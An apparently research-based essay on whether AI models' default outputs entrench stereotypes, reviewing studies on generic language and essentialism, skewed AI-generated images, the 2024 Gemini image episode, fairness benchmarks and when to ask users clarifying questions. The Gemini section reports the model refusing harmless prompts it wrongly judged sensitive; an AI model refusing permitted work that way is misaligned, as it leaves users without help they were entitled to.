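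Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found another way preference training might narrow a model's answers. Developers often use a reward model, which predicts people's ratings, in place of human raters. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many replies to open-ended requests, and found that reward models agreed less with people when people rated the replies about equally good. If a reward model scores one of two equally good replies higher, training will favour that reply.

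The same study found that models often repeat themselves. In 79 per cent of model-request pairs, the model's 50 replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, while unrelated replies scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar replies. When asked for a metaphor about time, they mostly compared it to a river. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether this repetition comes from the original data, preference training or something else.

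Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that replies to the same request will look similar even if their ideas differ. They found that between 20 and 32 per cent of reply pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the objection does not explain all the repetition. In the re-examination, 80.5 per cent of 750 metaphors about time mentioned a river, although time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested. Neither study collected answers from people, so we cannot tell whether the models as a group choose a river about as often as people do or exaggerate a human favourite.

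Like preference training, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, can narrow a model's output. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research that traced much of the loss of variety to this stage. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe a case in which Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the data from its later training. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that imitation can also leave models too varied, depending on the model and the data.

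Most of this evidence about training comes from language models, so it may not explain why six image models drew 3,000 female nurses. Image generators learn from captioned pictures and don't all go through the same later training stages. In language models, training makes less typical answers less likely but doesn't remove them. When Zhang and colleagues asked for five replies, each with a probability, instead of one, variety in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

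## Do default readings entrench stereotypes?

A model's defaults could strengthen stereotypes in two ways. The model might make general statements about social groups, such as "nurses are caring", when it answers questions or summarises text. Or it might avoid general statements but always give examples that fit the stereotype, as when six image models drew 3,000 nurses, all of them women. Psychologists have studied general statements for decades, though almost always with human speakers. Research on AI-made examples is newer and scarcer.

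### Essences and social groups

The main worry about general statements is that they change how people think about the group itself, not just about the property mentioned. Psychological essentialism is the belief that members of a category share a hidden nature that causes their common properties. Someone who essentialises tigers thinks that something inside a tiger gives it stripes, even if they can't say what. In *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*, Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie (2025) separate two parts of this belief, either of which a person can hold without the other. One is that the category is a natural kind, with sharp boundaries and members who are alike in ways nobody can see. The other is that an underlying cause, such as blood or genes, makes the members what they are.

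Essentialism is a theory about people's beliefs, and those beliefs can be wrong. The review *childhood essentialism* (2025) gives the example of people who treat the Indian caste system as natural and unchangeable, though it is a social construction with a long history.

The philosopher Sally Haslanger argued in 2011 that generics about social groups often lead hearers into this kind of mistake. As Neufeld and colleagues explain her argument, "women are submissive" communicates that women are submissive by nature, rather than because of their circumstances. Suppose that most wives in some society defer to their husbands because the law gives husbands control of the family's money. The generic might be a fair report of how most women there behave. But a hearer who attributes the behaviour to women's nature will see no reason to change the law. That hearer has given the generic a characteristic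 reading, when it is true, if at all, only on the majority reading.

Wodak, Leslie and Rhodes (2015), in *What a Loaded Generalization*, agree that hearers give social generics a characteristic reading by default, and add that even generics that praise a group can do harm. They cite a 2012 study in which children heard generics such as "Boys are good at this game". Both boys and girls then played worse and lost interest, especially after setbacks. Children who think success depends on inborn talent may see a setback as proof that they lack it. Wodak and colleagues don't recommend giving up all social generics, since some, such as "surgeons wear scrubs", are harmless.

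### The Zarpies

Psychologists mostly test whether generics cause essentialism by using invented groups, because people already have beliefs about real ones, such as women or Muslims. Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek published the best-known experiments in 2012. Adults and young children looked at a picture book about people called Zarpies. Each page showed one Zarpie with an unusual habit or feature. Some participants heard generics such as "Zarpies sleep in tall trees". Others heard "This Zarpie sleeps in tall trees" or "This one sleeps in tall trees". The researchers then asked, for example, whether a Zarpie child adopted by a woman who wasn't a Zarpie would grow up to be like its birth mother or its adoptive mother. Both adults and children gave more essentialist answers after hearing generics.

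Leshin, Leslie and Rhodes repeated the experiment with children online in a large preregistered study in 2021 and again found the effect. According to Rhodes and colleagues, the effects in this line of research last at least several days.

The effect of generics can also depend on what the speaker knows. In *Speaker knowledge modulates the effects of generic language on essentialist beliefs*, Stephenson, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested 448 children aged five to nine and 433 adults. The narrator either had lived in the Zarpies' town for a long time or had never been there and sounded unsure. In the first study, participants watched eight videos before answering any questions. When the narrator knew the town, adults' odds of giving an essentialist answer were 2.2 times as high after generics as after statements about individuals. When the narrator didn't know the town, the wording made no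 clear difference. Children's odds were only 1.2 times as high after generics, whichever narrator they heard. In the second study, participants answered each question right after the statement, so they had less to remember. Generics from the knowledgeable narrator then roughly tripled the odds for both adults and children, while generics from the other narrator again had no clear effect.

A model that answers confidently, and that users believe to be well informed, resembles the narrator who knew the town, but the experiment didn't include an AI speaker. The narrator who didn't know the town used hedges such as "I'm not sure if this is true", so the effect could depend on tone as well as knowledge. If tone matters, a model could weaken the effect by expressing uncertainty.

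### Why a generic might have this effect

Rhodes and colleagues propose that children learn from the form of a generic as well as its content. A child who hears "Boys play baseball" recognises that the sentence is about boys as a kind, and assumes that this kind exists independently of what people think. Children already expect some social categories to mark deep differences between people, and they look for clues about which ones do. A speaker who says "Boys play baseball" rather than "This boy plays baseball" or "Kids play baseball" suggests that boys are a distinct kind of person.

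On this account, a harmless generic can encourage essentialism, and a generic that contradicts a stereotype can do so too, at least in children. Generics can also affect beliefs about groups the speaker doesn't mention. Rhodes and colleagues describe an experiment in which children met two invented groups and heard that "Zarpies are good at painting pictures". The children concluded that the other group, the Gorps, were not good at it, but only if the speaker seemed to know both groups.

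A mathematical model by Zhang, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning about Inductive Potential from Generic Statements*, makes part of this proposal precise. In the model, θ is the probability that any given feature of a Zarpie is linked to being a Zarpie, and the listener begins by treating all values of θ as equally likely. A generic is true only if the feature it mentions is linked to the kind. In the simplest version, after n generics about different features,

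P(θ | n generics) ∝ θⁿ

and the average value of θ is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Sixteen generics therefore raise the average from 50 to 94 per cent, much as 16 heads in a row would convince someone that a coin was biased.

Taken literally, "This Zarpie eats flowers" provides no information about θ. But a listener may wonder why the speaker didn't use a generic, and conclude that eating flowers has nothing to do with being a Zarpie. If the listener drew this conclusion with certainty every time, 16 such statements would lower the average to about 6 per cent.

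The researchers tested these predictions with 284 American adults, who heard 16 generics, 16 statements about individuals or nothing. Participants then estimated how many Zarpies had features that nobody had mentioned, such as painting their hands yellow. As predicted, generics raised the estimates and statements about individuals lowered them. Generics therefore seem to make people expect members of a group to be alike in other ways too. This expectation isn't essentialism, because people can think that climbers have a lot in common without believing that anyone is born a climber.

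### Kinds without essences

The philosopher Jennifer Saul objected in 2017 that generics may not be to blame. Neufeld and colleagues report two of her examples. One is the quantified sentence "Many Asian men are abusive to women", and the other is a remark about one man, a friend of a friend who is Asian and abuses his wife. Neither is a generic, but both suggest a link between ethnicity and abuse, because the speaker would hardly have mentioned ethnicity otherwise. Saul also pointed out that many studies linking generics to essentialism compared generics only with statements about individuals, so sentences with "most" or "many" might have the same effect.

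Saul later helped to test this. *Language Signaling High Proportions and Generics Lead to Generalizing, but not Essentializing* (Hoicka, Saul and colleagues, 2021) again used Zarpies, and compared generics with sentences containing "most", "many", "some" and "this". The participants were 100 children aged five and six and 140 adults. Generics, "most" and "many" led adults, and to a lesser extent children, to expect other Zarpies to share the property, but did not increase essentialism. For example, people who heard that Zarpies sleep in tall trees expected a new Zarpie to do so, but didn't think a Zarpie child raised elsewhere would be especially likely to. In adults, "most" and "many" led to more generalizing than generics did.

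In 2019, Noyes and Keil reached a similar conclusion by separately measuring two beliefs adults held about an invented group called Vawns. Some questions tested whether people saw Vawns as a kind, for instance whether "all Vawns are basically the same". Others tested whether people thought Vawns had an essence, for instance whether a Vawn could ever stop being one. Generics had a large effect on whether people saw Vawns as a kind and a small effect on whether they thought Vawns had an essence. In further experiments, generics increased essentialism when they were about biological properties, as in "men grow beards", but not reliably when they were about customs or beliefs.

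Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, tested 240 American children aged four to nine. The children heard 16 generics about "Vawnsies", either biological ("Vawnsies feel sick when they drink milk") or cultural ("Vawnsies believe that fish talk to God"). With both types, most children agreed that a Vawnsie had a property because he or she was a Vawnsie. But when asked about a Vawnsie baby raised by an American, they expected the baby to have the Vawnsie properties in 65 per cent of their answers after biological generics and only 27 per cent after cultural ones. Four- and five-year-olds didn't distinguish between the two types. They expected the baby to have the properties in only 38 per cent of their answers, so they weren't essentialists by default.

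This experiment shows that content matters, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the generic form. Every child heard generics, so there was no comparison group that heard statements about individuals instead. Benitez, Leshin and Rhodes (2022) made that comparison in *The influence of linguistic form and causal explanations*. A speaker told participants either that Zarpies have striped hair or that one particular Zarpie does, and explained that the cause was either being born with it or learning to paint it. The 199 children essentialised Zarpies more after generics, whichever cause they heard. The 234 adults took both the cause and the wording into account.

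Rhodes and colleagues reply to the critics that essentialism has several components, so a study measuring only one can't show that generics have no effect on the others. They suggest that generics may encourage belief in natural kinds more consistently than belief in an underlying cause. This is consistent with *How and when do generic language and structural explanations shape essentialist beliefs* (Shapira, Wolcott and colleagues, 2025). Adults in that study rated invented groups on ten dimensions of essentialism. Generics raised the ratings more than quantified statements or statements about individuals did, and made the groups seem like natural kinds whose members have much in common.

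The reply explains much of the disagreement, but it also weakens the case against generics. Haslanger's argument is about causes, and if "women are submissive" mainly leads people to see women as a distinct kind, they could still blame the law for women's behaviour. There is good evidence that generics make a group seem like a coherent kind, but the evidence that they make its properties seem inborn is mixed and varies with the property and the hearer's age. Results also conflict on whether "most" is safer. Shapira's team found that generics had more effect than quantified statements, while Hoicka's found that neither affected essentialism.

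### "It is normal that men go fishing"

All these groups were invented, but *The Influence of Generics on Inherent Reasoning* (Guzmán-García and Lafraire, 2025) tested real stereotypes with 241 French adults. Participants read about men and women doing activities such as fishing, sewing and ironing, some typical of their sex and some not. One group read generics ("Men go fishing"), another read sentences with "most", and a third read sentences with "some". All participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that what each sentence described was normal, and explained why. The researchers counted an explanation as inherent if it appealed to features of the sex or the activity, such as "baking is a feminine hobby because it is refined", rather than to history or personal experience.

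| Wording | Average agreement that it is normal | Inherent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 4.97 | 24% |
| "Most" | 3.75 | 15% |
| "Some" | 5.49 | 18% |

Generics led to more inherent explanations than either quantifier, which supports Haslanger. The agreement ratings are harder to interpret. If they measured how strongly a sentence expresses a norm, "some" shouldn't have come out highest. People may agree more readily that it is normal for some men to iron than that it is normal for most men to, because they doubt that most men do. The French phrase *il est normal que* is also ambiguous, since it can mean either that something is usual or that it is proper.

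The researchers also looked at the gap between ratings for typical and untypical activities, which is a better measure of stereotyping. Compared with "most", generics widened the gap by 0.19 standard deviations through inherent explanations, but their remaining effect narrowed it by 0.30, just short of significance. The net effect was a narrowing of 0.11, so the study provides no evidence that generics increased stereotyping overall.

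### When every example fits the stereotype

Language models may rarely state crude stereotypes as generics. In the study by Abassy's team, they rejected "engineers are male" more firmly than people did. But a model that would never write "nurses are women" can still draw a woman every time it is asked for a nurse, so models may entrench stereotypes more through the examples they produce than through the generics they state.

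People can treat a series of pictures as a sample, even though a picture of one nurse isn't a claim about nurses in general. The Zarpies experiments provide little evidence about this, because each Zarpie in the book had a different feature, while a user who asks for several nurses and gets only women sees the same feature repeated. Hoicka's second study, with 100 children and 112 adults, came closer. Pictures showing that a large share of the group had a property didn't increase essentialism, and adults generalised less from the pictures than from generics. Examples may therefore affect beliefs about how common a property is without making it seem inborn.

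Glickman and Sharot (2025) tested the effect of AI pictures directly in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers, and 85 per cent of the results showed white men, although fewer than half of American financial managers are men. Participants looked at sets of six faces, a man and a woman from each of three ethnic groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man about 32 per cent of the time before seeing the AI pictures and 38 per cent afterwards. There was no such increase among people who saw abstract patterns instead.

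A rise of six percentage points after a brief exposure is notable, but the study measured judgements made soon afterwards, and nobody knows how long the change lasts. Participants may also have guessed from the pictures which answer the researchers wanted. If they instead treated the pictures as evidence about real managers, they reasoned sensibly from an unrepresentative sample. Ordinary users might learn less from a picture they requested for a slide, or more from seeing hundreds of such pictures over a year.

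*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports that women looked younger than men across occupations in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women. Nine language models had learned the same association. In an experiment with 459 Americans, searching Google for pictures of occupations strengthened this bias in participants' beliefs about workers' ages and in their hiring preferences. Participants saw search results rather than AI-generated pictures, but the experiment shows that a skewed set of examples can change beliefs even when no one states a generalization.

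The same researchers had ChatGPT write and assess CVs. It portrayed women as younger and less experienced than men, and rated older men highest. An employer who used such ratings could disadvantage older women even if no one's beliefs had changed.

Stories can also support a stereotype through their wording. Beukeboom (2025), in *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language*, describes a scale that runs from concrete actions to lasting traits: "A hits B", "A hurts B", "A hates B", "A is aggressive". People tend to describe behaviour that contradicts a stereotype more concretely than behaviour that fits it, which makes the unexpected behaviour look like a one-off. If a model writes about as many male nurses as female nurses, but the women "are caring" while the men "held a patient's hand", counting the men and women would miss the difference in wording.

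### From default to later text

Defaults can entrench stereotypes over time only if they affect what models produce, that output affects what people believe, and those beliefs affect the text and pictures that later models learn from. The evidence gets weaker with each step.

| Link | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Default to output | Thousands of pictures and stories from many models | Strong, though results vary between models |
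| Output to belief | Zarpies studies with human speakers; a few studies of pictures | Moderate for people's generics, limited for AI examples |
| Belief to people's own words | Experiments with parents; retelling studies | Suggestive, with some conflicting results |
| People's and models' text to later models | Mostly inference from how training works | Weak |

The best evidence for the third link comes from the original Zarpies research. When Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek led parents to hold essentialist views about Zarpies, the parents used more than twice as many generics about them when talking to their children. *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping* (Benitez, Foster-Hanson and Rhodes, 2026) studied 192 parent–child pairs and found that, in ordinary life, parents who use more generics about gender tend to have children who essentialise gender more. That correlation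 can't show whether the parents' words or something else in the home shaped the children's beliefs.

Other results suggest that people can use generics about a group without essentializing it. Neufeld and colleagues report that in Noyes and Keil's 2019 study, people became about equally likely to produce generics whether they read that a group was biological or social. Bailey and Knobe (2023) found that describing a group in biological, essentialist terms didn't make people more willing to endorse generics about it. Seeing a group as a kind may be enough to make people talk about it in generics.

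Information also changes as people pass it on. *The Evolution of Empathy and Women's Precarious Leadership Appointments* describes an experiment in which one person learned the traits of various cartoon aliens and told a second person what they remembered, and so on through seven people. The descriptions lost details and became simpler and easier to remember. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes a similar study with a story that partly contradicted gender stereotypes. The first two people to retell it kept the contradictory details, but people further along the chain retained them less well. A model that fills gaps with stereotyped details could speed up this process, though neither experiment included a language model.

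The last link depends on how much training material comes from models and whether developers filter it. Suppose that women make up 75 per cent of the nurses in human-made material labelled simply "a nurse", and that training raises this to 90 per cent in a model's output, as it does when γ is 2 in the formula for preference training. If a fifth of the next model's training material comes from the current model, the share of women there rises to 78 per cent. After several rounds it settles at about 79 per cent. If half the material comes from models, it settles at about 86 per cent.

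In this calculation the skew grows, but not without limit, because people keep producing the same material as before. It would grow further if the models' output also changed what people wrote and drew, but that step in the chain has the least direct evidence. Even if the skew didn't grow, a model that keeps drawing female nurses while more men enter the profession could slow the change in people's beliefs.

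## Can a different default weaken stereotypes?

If a model's defaults can strengthen stereotypes, changing the defaults might weaken those stereotypes. A model could answer a stereotype with a general statement that contradicts it, correct stereotypes that users express, or vary the people in its pictures and stories. Some evidence supports each policy, but well-meant wording can fail to weaken a stereotype, and varying the people in a picture can sometimes make it inaccurate.

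### "Girls are as good as boys at maths"

The most direct reply to a stereotype is a generic that contradicts it. People often phrase such generics as comparisons, and Chestnut and Markman (2018), in *Girls Are as Good as Boys at Math*, tested whether this works. In each of two experiments, 640 American adults said which sex is naturally more skilled at something or which has to work harder at it. The first experiment was about maths and the second about verbal ability. Most participants had just read a summary of real research that found no difference between the sexes, and the summaries differed in how they worded this finding. The table shows how many participants credited more natural ability to the sex that the stereotype favours. (The researchers counted "girls have to work harder" as crediting boys with more ability, and vice versa.)

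| Wording of the summary | Maths: favoured boys | Verbal ability: favoured girls |
|---|---|---|
| No summary | 67% | 80% |
| Girls do as well as boys | 71% | 62% |
| Boys do as well as girls | 32% | 86% |
| Girls and boys do equally well | 52% | 63% |
| Boys and girls do equally well | 53% | 70% |

The sentence "Girls do as well as boys" did nothing to weaken the stereotype about maths, although the summary covered tests taken by about seven million students. Chestnut and Markman argue that such a sentence makes the group named second the standard. "Zebras are like horses" sounds more natural than "horses are like zebras" because people consider horses more typical. In the same way, "girls do as well as boys" suggests that boys set the standard and that girls have worked to reach it.

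Participants had to choose one sex, so a result near 50 per cent may mean that they saw no difference and guessed. They may also have reported what they thought the writer believed. A third experiment suggests that readers don't notice the problem. In it, 384 people rated sentences from −100 (definitely not biased) to +100 (definitely biased). Sentences like "girls do just as well as boys at math" averaged −44, compared with −71 for "girls and boys do equally well" and +55 for sentences that stated an inequality. *"Girls Are as Good as Boys" Implies Boys Are Better* concludes that the effect occurs only when people aren't explicitly aware of the wording.

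A model can avoid this problem by writing "girls and boys do equally well at maths", which is just as short and accurate.

### "Gorps can make pizzas too"

Another common reply to a stereotype is that the other group can do the same thing, as in "boys can wear make-up too". *Not all generics are created equal* (Arnold, Mukherji and Rhodes, 2024) tested the effect of this reply with two invented groups. In the first study, 153 students read sentences such as "Zarpies make pizzas. Gorps can make pizzas too." They then rated, from 0 to 100, how many members of each group make pizzas, how much those members like it and how good they are at it. The students rated Gorps about 30 points lower than Zarpies on how many make pizzas, and about 17 points lower on interest and skill. When the second sentence was "Gorps make pizzas", the ratings for the two groups didn't reliably differ.

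Three more studies tested why the wording mattered. The gap in estimated prevalence between "do" and "can" was 15 points when participants read about only one group, so "can" is a weaker claim even on its own. The gap grew to 33 points when they read both sentences together, because a reader who has just seen "Zarpies make pizzas" can tell that the speaker avoided saying the same of Gorps. The word "too" had little effect. "Gorps make pizzas too" produced a gap of only 2 points, compared with 21 for "Gorps can make pizzas too". Participants also thought it slightly less acceptable for Gorps to make pizzas when the sentence said they "can". The pattern was similar when the sentences came from two schoolchildren in conversation.

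These participants had no earlier beliefs about Gorps, so the studies don't show what "boys can wear make-up too" does to someone who thinks that boys can't or shouldn't. Saying this might still be better than saying nothing, but it is unlikely to make the two groups seem equal.

Benitez and colleagues found that parents hedged 59 per cent of their counter-stereotypic generics with words such as "can" or "sometimes", compared with about a quarter of the generics that fitted a stereotype. Parents who used more counter-stereotypic generics, such as "Girls play football!", also had children who essentialised gender more. Benitez and colleagues therefore suggest praising individuals instead, as in "That girl is great at soccer!"

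This correlation is based on little speech, because the average parent produced only about one counter-stereotypic generic in the recorded conversation. The link with the children's own gender stereotypes was not significant. The influence could also run from child to parent, because a parent whose child insists that football is for boys has more reason to say that girls play football.

Defenders of social generics reply that a generic conveys a stable pattern without specifying its cause, which may be social. "Women face discrimination at work" generalises about women but attributes the pattern to their circumstances rather than their nature. Weaker sentences can also fail to contradict a stereotype, since someone who believes that girls are bad at maths can agree that some girls are good at it. The experiments with Vawns support part of this reply, since children and adults who heard generics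 about a group's customs mostly didn't conclude that members were born that way.

Rhodes and colleagues worry that even "Girls are great at math" presents girls as a distinct kind of person, and the reply doesn't remove that worry. But the worry applies to any generic about girls, whereas a writer can easily avoid the comparison with boys and the word "can".

### Correcting a generic

When a user writes a generic such as "girls hate maths", the model can deny it, narrow it to particular people or widen it to a larger group. *Form Over Content*, a 2019 conference paper, compared some of these options in experiments with 237 children aged five to seven. The children heard a generic such as "Zarpies have striped hair", followed by a contradiction. Some contradictions were still about the whole group ("Zarpies don't have striped hair"), while others limited the property to one individual ("No,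 THIS Zarpie has striped hair").

Children who heard the denial believed more strongly that Zarpies share some inner cause of their features. This fits the idea that children learn from a generic's form as well as its content, since both speakers treat Zarpies as a group worth generalising about. In a further test with gender, "No, THIS girl has flurp hair" led to lower essentialism than "Yes, girls have flurp hair".

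The published version of this work, with 497 children aged four to seven, has more mixed results. Narrowing the claim to one individual made children less likely to think the category explains what its members are like. No correction changed their beliefs about whether features are inherited, and the corrections had inconsistent effects on what they expected of other members. Widening a claim about one sex to a broader category was the only correction that made children less likely to endorse gender norms.

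If a user says "girls hate maths", the model might narrow the claim by replying "It sounds as if your daughter hates maths", or widen it by replying "Lots of children find maths frustrating". Either could be better than "No, girls love maths". But the new claim needs grounds, and the conversation may not show whether the user has a daughter. Some questions also need an answer about the whole group. If a user asks whether women are worse drivers than men, replying with an anecdote about one careful woman would evade the question.

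*Deconstructing Stereotypes* (Damo, Urios Alacreu et al., 2026) studied replies to online hate speech. It labelled hateful messages in English, Spanish and Italian by the type of trait, such as criminality or low intelligence, and by whether the stereotype covered every member of a group, covered most members, or treated the trait as inborn. Small language models then wrote replies with or without this information. Replies written with it received higher ratings for factual content, relevance, strength of argument and likely effectiveness.

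The study doesn't show that narrowing a claim persuades anyone. The models received the scope label together with the other labels, so it's unclear how much the scope label contributed on its own. The "effectiveness" ratings measured how persuasive a reply seemed, not whether it changed readers' minds. The labels also depend on a disputed theory. Damo and colleagues put generics in the same class as claims about most members, whereas Haslanger would expect many listeners to hear "women are submissive" as a claim about women's nature.

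### Varied examples and unvaried language

A model can produce examples that don't fit a stereotype, such as a story about a male nurse, instead of contradicting the stereotype. Damo and colleagues cite psychological research in which exposure to such examples reduced stereotyping, although the effect varied between stereotypes and groups. Examples also avoid the problem of the generic form, since a story about one male nurse is not a generalization about men.

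Some language models already depart from the expected balance. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) had current models write personas and biographies of people in various occupations without specifying their sex. Women appeared more often than men across occupations, and an early version of the paper reports signs that developers had changed the gender balance of their models' output. Yet the models still described women and men differently, in ways that repeated stereotypes. Mickel and colleagues note that improving who is represented doesn't necessarily improve how those people are described.

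Beukeboom's work on wording points to the same weakness. Wording is harder to fix than the count, because no single adjective is a mistake and you can see the pattern only by comparing many stories. Image models have a related problem, since the rewriting and steering methods in IMPLICIT-Bench helped much more when the researchers specified which stereotype to avoid.

A different default can also look balanced on average across occupations while some jobs remain badly skewed. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared labour statistics with the race and sex of characters that models invented for 41 occupations. The models often overrepresented women in high-status professions where women are a minority, which some people might welcome as aspirational. But the largest departures from the statistics were in jobs with strong stereotypes, such as housekeeper and security guard.

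### The Gemini episode

A model that adds variety without considering the context can produce historically inaccurate pictures, as Google's chatbot Gemini did in February 2024. Three weeks earlier, Google had launched a feature for making pictures of people. According to MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024), users who asked for Nazi-era German soldiers received racially diverse groups, and requests for figures like the American Founding Fathers returned some people who weren't white. Google then stopped Gemini from making pictures of people.

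In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) wrote that the company had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog, he wrote, probably doesn't want people of only one ethnicity. But a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical setting, should produce what the user asked for.

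Raghavan described two errors. Google's tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", so the model overcorrected some pictures. The model also became more cautious over time than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

Gemini's pictures of the soldiers went wrong because it applied its default where it shouldn't have. "A person walking a dog" leaves ethnicity open, so a model needs some default. "German soldiers in 1943" doesn't mention ethnicity either, but the date and the army largely settle it. The episode is good evidence against adding variety to every picture, but variety could still have worked for the dog walkers.

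### When equal treatment is the mistake

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, see the Gemini pictures as part of a wider problem. Many developers and researchers assume that a fair model treats all groups alike. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models, and 32 relied on this assumption. But treating groups alike can be wrong. American law, for example, allows a synagogue to prefer Jewish candidates for executive director and applies the compulsory draft only to men.

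Wang and colleagues call the ability to recognise such cases difference awareness. To measure it, they wrote eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Each set has 1,000 questions where the right answer singles out one of two groups and 1,000 where the groups should be treated alike. They calculated two scores:

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

On the questions that call for a distinction, A is the number of times the model chose the right group, B the wrong group and C neither. On the other questions, D and E are the numbers of times it wrongly singled out one group or the other. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions of the first kind right and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of the second kind. It scores 600/1,000 = 0.60 on DiffAware and 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75 on CtxtAware. A model that always answered "neither" would score zero on DiffAware, although it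 would look perfectly fair on many older tests.

Two of the ten models, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, scored at least 0.95 on established fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered DiffAware. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but said that neither sex was when prompted to be fair. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware, because the models also reported differences where there were none.

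Those models date from 2024, but newer ones have similar trouble. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They had ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether group membership should matter before answering the question. This method had the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But a model can also raise its DiffAware score by making too many distinctions, so the 28 wins alone don't show better judgement. In some cases, correcting the model's first decision didn't improve its final answer.

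All the questions in this later study concerned values, and some of the official answers are contestable. One question asks whether colleges should make a greater effort to recruit Black Americans, White Americans, or neither as teachers. The test marks "Black Americans" as correct because they are underrepresented, but opponents of affirmative action would disagree. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users may hold other values, and they keep such questions separate from factual ones about law or statistics.

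They left requests such as "Write a story about a nurse" out of their tests. Such a request doesn't specify whether the story should reflect the world as it is or as it should be, so neither score can identify the right answer. For these cases they favour offering the user several options.

### Whose standard should a default follow?

When a request leaves a person's sex or ethnicity open, developers disagree about what the default should match. The disagreement predates current models. *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?* (2019) compared pictures of four occupations on several websites with American labour statistics. Pictures in The New York Times showed a smaller share of women among nurses than the statistics did, and a larger share among civil engineers. Both differences are errors if the aim is accuracy, but improvements if the aim is equality.

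The best argument for matching actual proportions is that people learn from examples. If users treat a model's pictures as a sample of the world, as participants seemed to do after seeing AI-made financial managers, the sample should be representative. A model that showed half of all surgeons as women could also lead people to think surgery no longer has a problem recruiting women. But the proportions depend on the country and year, which a request for "a nurse" doesn't specify. Matching them also makes small groups almost invisible. If a group makes up one per cent of a profession, a user who asks for ten pictures has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing any of its members.

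Supporters of equal representation are concerned that minorities become invisible. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) argues that models erase minorities when they converge on majority groups, and that this can lead to unfair decisions later. When a model invents a nurse, it has no factual reason to favour the larger group, because it isn't describing real nurses. But equal representation requires choosing which groups to include. Splitting pictures between men and women leaves out non-binary people, and ten pictures can't be divided equally among all the world's ethnic groups.

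Counting the groups shown may also miss how they are depicted. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) criticises the field for treating representation mainly as fair distribution. It distinguishes leaving a group out from depicting it with a dominant group's symbols, which erases what is distinctive about it. A set of wedding pictures could include couples from ten countries, and so pass a count of ethnicities, but show them all in white dresses and dark suits.

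The third standard is the user's likely purpose. The best argument for it is that the other two standards work for some requests but not others, as the table shows.

| Request | Actual proportions | Equal split | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses for a chart of today's workforce | Mostly women | Half women | Mostly women |
| A nurse for a poster to recruit men | Probably a woman | Either | A man |
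| German soldiers in 1943 | Nearly all white men | A mixture | Nearly all white men |
| "A nurse", with no context | Probably a woman | Either | Unclear |

Raghavan's defence of variety is also based on purpose, meaning what people who ask for football players probably want. But purpose can't settle the case in the last row, which may be the most common one. Looking only at each user's purpose also misses the combined effect of many requests. A thousand users may each be satisfied with a female nurse, though none of them intends all thousand nurses to be women.

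A model should therefore consider the purpose of a request first, because the purpose can rule out both the diverse Nazi soldiers and the woman on a poster meant to recruit men. Where the purpose leaves the choice open, the developer still needs a rule for varying the results across users. Whether that rule should follow real proportions or an equal split is a question of values that experiments can't settle. *Generating the Modal Worker* recommends that evaluations make such choices explicit and adjustable. Developers could likewise publish the rule their model follows and let users change it.

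## When should a model assume, ask or cover several readings?

The purpose of a request often fits more than one reading. The model can assume one, ask the user which they meant, or cover several in its response. A wrong assumption produces something the user can't use, a question makes the user wait and type, and a response that covers several readings is longer and harder to use. One way to choose is to compare the options' expected losses. An option's expected loss is how bad each possible result would be times its probability, added up over all the results.

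### Eggs and dairy

Take the request "Plan a menu for vegetarians". Most vegetarians eat eggs and dairy, but some people use the word for a diet without either. Suppose 70 per cent of users who send this request would accept eggs and dairy and 30 per cent would not. On an invented scale of inconvenience to the user, a menu they can't serve rates 10 and a question rates 1. A menu with a substitute for every dish that contains eggs or dairy rates 2, because it is longer and means more cooking.

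A model that assumes eggs and dairy are fine will be wrong 30 per cent of the time, for an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3. Covering both readings has a loss of 2 and asking has a loss of 1, so the model should ask. If the loss from a wrong menu were only 2, perhaps because the user just wanted a few ideas, assuming would have an expected loss of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and be the best option.

In general, let p be the probability of the reading the model would adopt and L the cost of a wrong response. Then

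cost of assuming = (1 − p) × L

If a model assumes the most likely reading, its expected loss is (1 − p)L, where p is the probability that the reading is right and L is the loss if it is wrong. The model should compare this with the loss from asking a question, q, and the loss from covering several readings, c, and choose the option with the lowest loss. Asking is better than assuming when p is below 1 − q/L. For example, if the loss is 10 for a wrong menu and 1 for a question, the model should ask rather than assume unless its reading has more than a 90 per cent chance of being right.

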